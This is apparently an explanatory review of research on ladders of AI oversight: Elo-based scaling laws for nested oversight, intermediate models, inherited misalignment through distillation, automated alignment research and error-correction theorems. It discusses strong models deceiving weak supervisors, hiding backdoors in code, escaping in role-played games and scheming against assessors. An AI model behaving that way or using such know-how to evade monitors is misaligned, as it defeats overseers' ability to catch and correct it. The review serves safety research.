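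The researchers then put two models of intermediate size between the teacher and the student, each teaching the next, and the results improved, especially for the largest students. On language tasks the intermediate models helped only slightly, and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer they didn't help at all. That makes sense, because a wider gap between teacher and student hadn't made the results worse in those tasks.

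Later tests also had mixed results. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo as an intermediate step between a weak teacher and GPT-4o mini. The extra step gave some protection, but the weak teacher still lowered the final model's accuracy too much. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) looked at strong models that deceive a weak supervisor about things the supervisor doesn't know. Adding an intermediate model consistently reduced the deception but didn't eliminate it, perhaps because the intermediate model knew some of what the weak supervisor didn't.

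### Scoring the overseer and the overseen

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often a whole ladder would succeed. They call the ladder "nested scalable oversight" and treat each step as a game in which a stronger model tries to evade oversight and a weaker one tries to stop it.

They rate the players with Elo scores, as in chess. Every model gets one score for its skill as an overseer and another for its skill as the opponent. If the overseer's score is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

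1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues then relate these scores to general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expect a curve with up to three parts. It starts flat, because a model too weak to play the game gains nothing from being slightly smarter. It then rises in a straight line, and it flattens again when the model plays as well as anyone can, which happens quickly in tic-tac-toe. The slope of the rising part is the number of points of game skill a model gains for each point of general ability.

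A developer builds a ladder by dividing the gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final model into n equal steps. The overseer at each step has to win, so the ladder's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Williamson's formula for loss of control in firms multiplies in the same way.

### How many steps to take

With both slopes equal to 1, the calculation depends on two numbers. The general gap is the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final model. The domain gap is the difference between the final model's skill as an opponent and the first overseer's skill as an overseer. At every step, the opponent is ahead by

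domain gap − general gap + (general gap / n)

The following table uses a general gap of 500.

| Steps | Domain gap of −500 | Domain gap of 300 | Domain gap of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 15.1% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 18.4% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 16.4% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 13.5% | 0.03% |

In the middle column, an overseer facing an opponent of the same general ability would be 200 points ahead (500 − 300). If it covers the whole gap in one step, it is 300 points behind and wins 15.1% of the time. With two steps, it is 50 points behind at each, so it wins each step 43% of the time and both 18.4% of the time. With three steps, it is 33 points ahead at each and wins each one 55% of the time, but it is less likely to win all three than to win both steps in the two-step case.

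However small the steps, a 200-point lead gives at most a 76% chance of winning each one, so adding steps eventually lowers the chance of winning them all.

In the last column, the overseer is 200 points behind even against an opponent of equal ability, so the smallest possible step has only a 24% chance of success. Each extra step multiplies the overall chance by another small number. A single step across the full gap is unlikely to succeed, but it is more likely to succeed than any series of smaller steps.

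A short calculation shows that dividing the climb can help only if the overseer has a lead at equal ability. Suppose it has none, and the odds against it over the full climb are Q to 1. One step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + Q). Dividing the climb in two makes the odds √Q to 1 at each step, so the ladder succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + √Q)² = 1 / (1 + 2√Q + Q)

which is always smaller. With a general gap of 500, for example, success falls from 5.3% with one step to 3.7% with two.

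Engels and colleagues show that as the lead grows, the best number of steps approaches a limit equal to the general gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap. For a gap of 500 the limit is 2.9, which fits the first column of the table, where three steps are best.

### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play four games against one another. They then used the fitted curves to calculate how often the best ladder would succeed when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer.

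| Game | The overseer must | The opponent must | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing both | Win the argument for its assigned side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help four other villagers find a hidden killer and vote him out | Eliminate enough villagers before they find him | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Flag a program with a hidden malicious function | Hide a working one | 10.0% |
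| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Escape | 9.4% |

A judge who chose at random would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks.

The models played the individual games, but nobody ran a complete ladder. The models' general ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377, so a gap of 400 is wider than any that Engels and colleagues could test. This matters a lot for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest opponents won hardly more than half of their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% comes from extending a steep line beyond the data.

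The games took place between February and April 2025, and the strongest player was a version of GPT-4o. The percentages therefore come from models that are now far behind the best ones.

The slopes may be more useful than the percentages. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents, which favors a ladder. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster than the overseers because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked at all. The overseers caught working backdoors from stronger models about as often as those from weaker ones.

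Overseers may not keep getting better at oversight as their general ability grows. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no clear link between how capable nine newer monitors were and how much they missed, although a sample that small would reveal only a strong link.

For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the US safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation. For a ladder to fail only once in 10,000 attempts, with slopes of 1 and a general gap of 500, the overseers would need a lead of about 1,960 points at equal ability. A developer might also have to climb repeatedly as models improve. At 97.6% per climb, the best figure in the earlier table, the chance of at least one failure is above 50% after 29 climbs.

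### When one step affects the next

Multiplying the chances assumes that the result of one step doesn't affect the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors grow or shrink.

Some kinds of dependence between steps would make a ladder more likely to work. If two steps each have a 43% chance of success and the same circumstances decide both, they succeed or fail together, so the ladder works 43% of the time, compared with 18.4% if the steps were independent. Dependence has the opposite effect on gates in series, where shared mistakes hurt because one success is enough to stop a fault.

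It is more worrying if a model passes with a flaw that makes it a worse overseer. If every step of a five-step ladder has a 95% chance of succeeding, the whole ladder succeeds 77% of the time. If each step leaves the next overseer a little weaker, so that the chances fall from 95% to 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%, the ladder succeeds only 44% of the time.

The games also leave out what has to happen after a model is caught. An overseer that catches a model hiding a backdoor wins the game, but the model is no more trustworthy than before. Somebody has to retrain it and check whether the retraining worked. In the formula, the losing model becomes the overseer for the next step without any of this.

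### Flaws inherited through training

A flaw can pass from one model to the next through training data. In the chess, language and preference tests, the students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that larger students copied fewer mistakes on the language tasks, which is mildly encouraging for a ladder of increasingly large models.

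Other flaws are harder to see. Developers often train a "student" model on text from a "teacher" model. In an effect called subliminal learning, the student picks up the teacher's preferences, and even harmful tendencies, after filters have removed every visible trace of them from the text. An inspector who read all the training data would find nothing wrong. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect in seven new tasks.

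The effect seems to require that the teacher and student share a base model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it doesn't appear when they started from different ones. Building each step of the ladder from a separate base model might therefore prevent the effect, whereas repeatedly updating the same model would not.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment also passes from teacher to student when the teacher only scores text that the student wrote. An overseer in a ladder would do something similar, so a flawed overseer could pass on its faults without writing any of the training text.

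These experiments mostly cover a single handover. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studied models trained repeatedly on their own outputs. Models that began aligned became misaligned, even though the initial outputs were safe. The cause is uncertain, and each model learned from itself instead of from an overseer. But the result shows that an aligned first model and harmless-looking data don't guarantee an aligned last model.

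The overseer can drift too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that if developers update an evaluator using outputs it has already approved, they may strengthen its blind spots. For example, an evaluator that never detects invented citations will approve reports containing them. If its next version learns from those reports, it may learn to treat invented citations as normal.

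### When AI researchers vouch for the next model

A flaw can also pass from one model to the next through research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make AI safe. Agent N works with people to estimate the chance that Agent N+1 is "scheming", meaning it secretly pursues its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

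Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute assume for the sake of argument that no researcher, human or AI, is trying to sabotage the work. They argue that the plan could still lead a developer to release a dangerous model while very confident that it is safe.

Much of the research can't be checked against known answers. Nobody can safely put a very capable model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what those results imply about the more capable model. People are often bad at such judgments, and agents that learn from people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

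Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a scheming test, revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Even if every paper is sound, combining them can go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest Agent N+1 is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the developer initially thinks the agent is as likely to be scheming as not. A paper is always reassuring if the agent isn't scheming, and is reassuring one time in three if it is. If the papers' errors are independent, ten reassuring papers reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000.

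Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, all ten papers would be reassuring about the agent whether or not it was scheming. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about 9%, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

Science usually recovers from mistakes like this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a developer who releases a misaligned agent may not get the chance to learn from the mistake, and in the ladder that agent would also assess its own successor.

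Each assessment therefore has to establish whether the next agent is scheming and, if that agent will also do research, whether anyone will be able to judge its work well enough to assess the agent after it. The ladder would also fail if an agent were honest but nobody could evaluate its research.

Bowkis and colleagues make a theoretical case and don't estimate how often such errors would occur. Current agents make errors in research, but people can still catch many of them. Agents also do well when the goal is clear. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could fix known problems, such as flattering the user, when benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether a fix had worked. This doesn't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, who are concerned with deciding what to measure and what the measurements mean.

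They suggest, for example, having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers that people have time to check. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, which would show how much the summary had lost.

### Checks that reach several steps back

A developer could also go back and recheck the earlier steps. *Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) studies mathematically when this is enough to stop an old mistake from spreading. It models a growing body of claims, such as scientific papers or pieces of software, in which each new claim builds on one earlier claim. New claims are more likely to build on a claim that many others already build on.

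A new claim contains a fresh mistake with probability ε. With probability p, the person adding it checks it and the chain of claims it depends on, up to k steps back. If the check finds a mistake, or a claim already withdrawn as false, everyone stops using the claims on the path between that point and the new claim. Other claims that depend on the same mistake stay in use, because nobody tells their authors.

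In the simplest version, the first claim is false and nobody adds new mistakes, so everything built on that claim is unsound. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove the following.

| How often people check | How far back | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6/7 of the time | 5 steps or more | It always dies out |
| At most 1/4 of the time | Any distance | It may survive forever |
| Any rate below 100% | 2 steps | It may survive forever |

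They don't know what happens between 1/4 and 6/7.

A two-step check isn't enough because withdrawing a claim leaves the claims built on it in place. If people withdraw a claim that three others build on, each of the three becomes the head of its own cluster of unsound claims. The check can expose a head only when somebody builds directly on it, because it has to go through the head to reach the withdrawn claim. People then remove the head, but each claim built directly on it becomes the head of a new cluster. New clusters can form faster than people remove them.

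The figures of 6/7 and 5 come from a kind of bookkeeping. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues give every unsound claim a weight that doubles with each step away from the head of its cluster and also grows with its number of direct followers. Let W be a cluster's total weight, and let D be its number of claims plus the number of links between them. A new claim adds at most 3W/D on average. A check that gets past the head removes it and moves everything else at least one step closer to the top, so the total falls by at least half. In a cluster of k or more claims, the chance of such a check is at least p(2k − 3)/D. The average change in weight is therefore less than

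(W/D) × (3 − p(2k − 3)/2)

The weight tends to shrink if p(2k − 3) is at least 6. With k = 5, p must be at least 6/7. With k = 4, p would have to be at least 6/5, which is impossible, so the proof leaves open whether four steps are enough. Smaller clusters also require p to be at least 6/7.

Even when people keep adding new mistakes, frequent and deep enough checks eventually remove each one. The share of claims in use that are unsound is then at most a constant times ε(1 − p) at any time, where ε(1 − p) is roughly the rate at which unchecked mistakes enter. Most errors are therefore removed before many later claims build on them.

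Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2024), in *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes*, extend the result to claims that build on several others, and to a small share of claims that a saboteur adds on purpose. They also show that checking further back can't make up for checking too rarely. If people check less often than they make mistakes, errors can survive however far back the checks go. (For the simplest case they give a minimum depth of four steps, whereas the corrected proof by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues needs five, so their other exact depths may be slightly too low as well.)

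Their checks may also be imperfect. The 6/7 threshold applies to the share of new claims that people check multiplied by the chance that a check recognizes a mistake. If checkers miss 10% of the mistakes in the claims they check, they have to check about 95% of new claims to reach it. If they miss more than one in seven, they can't reach it even by checking everything.

The theorem assumes that every kind of mistake has the same chance of detection. If all the checkers share a blind spot, they will miss any mistake that falls in it, so the theorem gives no protection against such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry about correlated errors of this kind.

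A ladder of models also gives people fewer opportunities to check than a growing scientific literature does, because each generation adds only one model. Suppose a developer fully reviews half of its new models, chosen at random, and each review also re-examines the evidence for the previous k models. A flaw then has k + 1 chances to be reviewed, and the probability that it escapes them all is 0.5^(k + 1), which is 25% if reviews go back one model and 1.6% if they go back five. Later reviews don't go back far enough to cover it. If every review uses the same faulty method, the flaw escapes no matter how many reviews cover it.

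Finding the flaw five models later may also be too late. The theorems show that errors eventually die out, which is reassuring for a library of papers but less so if the flawed model has been in use the whole time.

Some developers of self-improving systems could use a simpler check of the same type. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a safeguard that compares each new version with the original model instead of the one before it. Suppose a developer accepts any version that scores within 2 points of the last one on some measure of behavior. After ten versions, the model could be 20 points from where it started, even though every version passed. Comparing each version with the original would reveal this drift, but not a flaw that the original already had.
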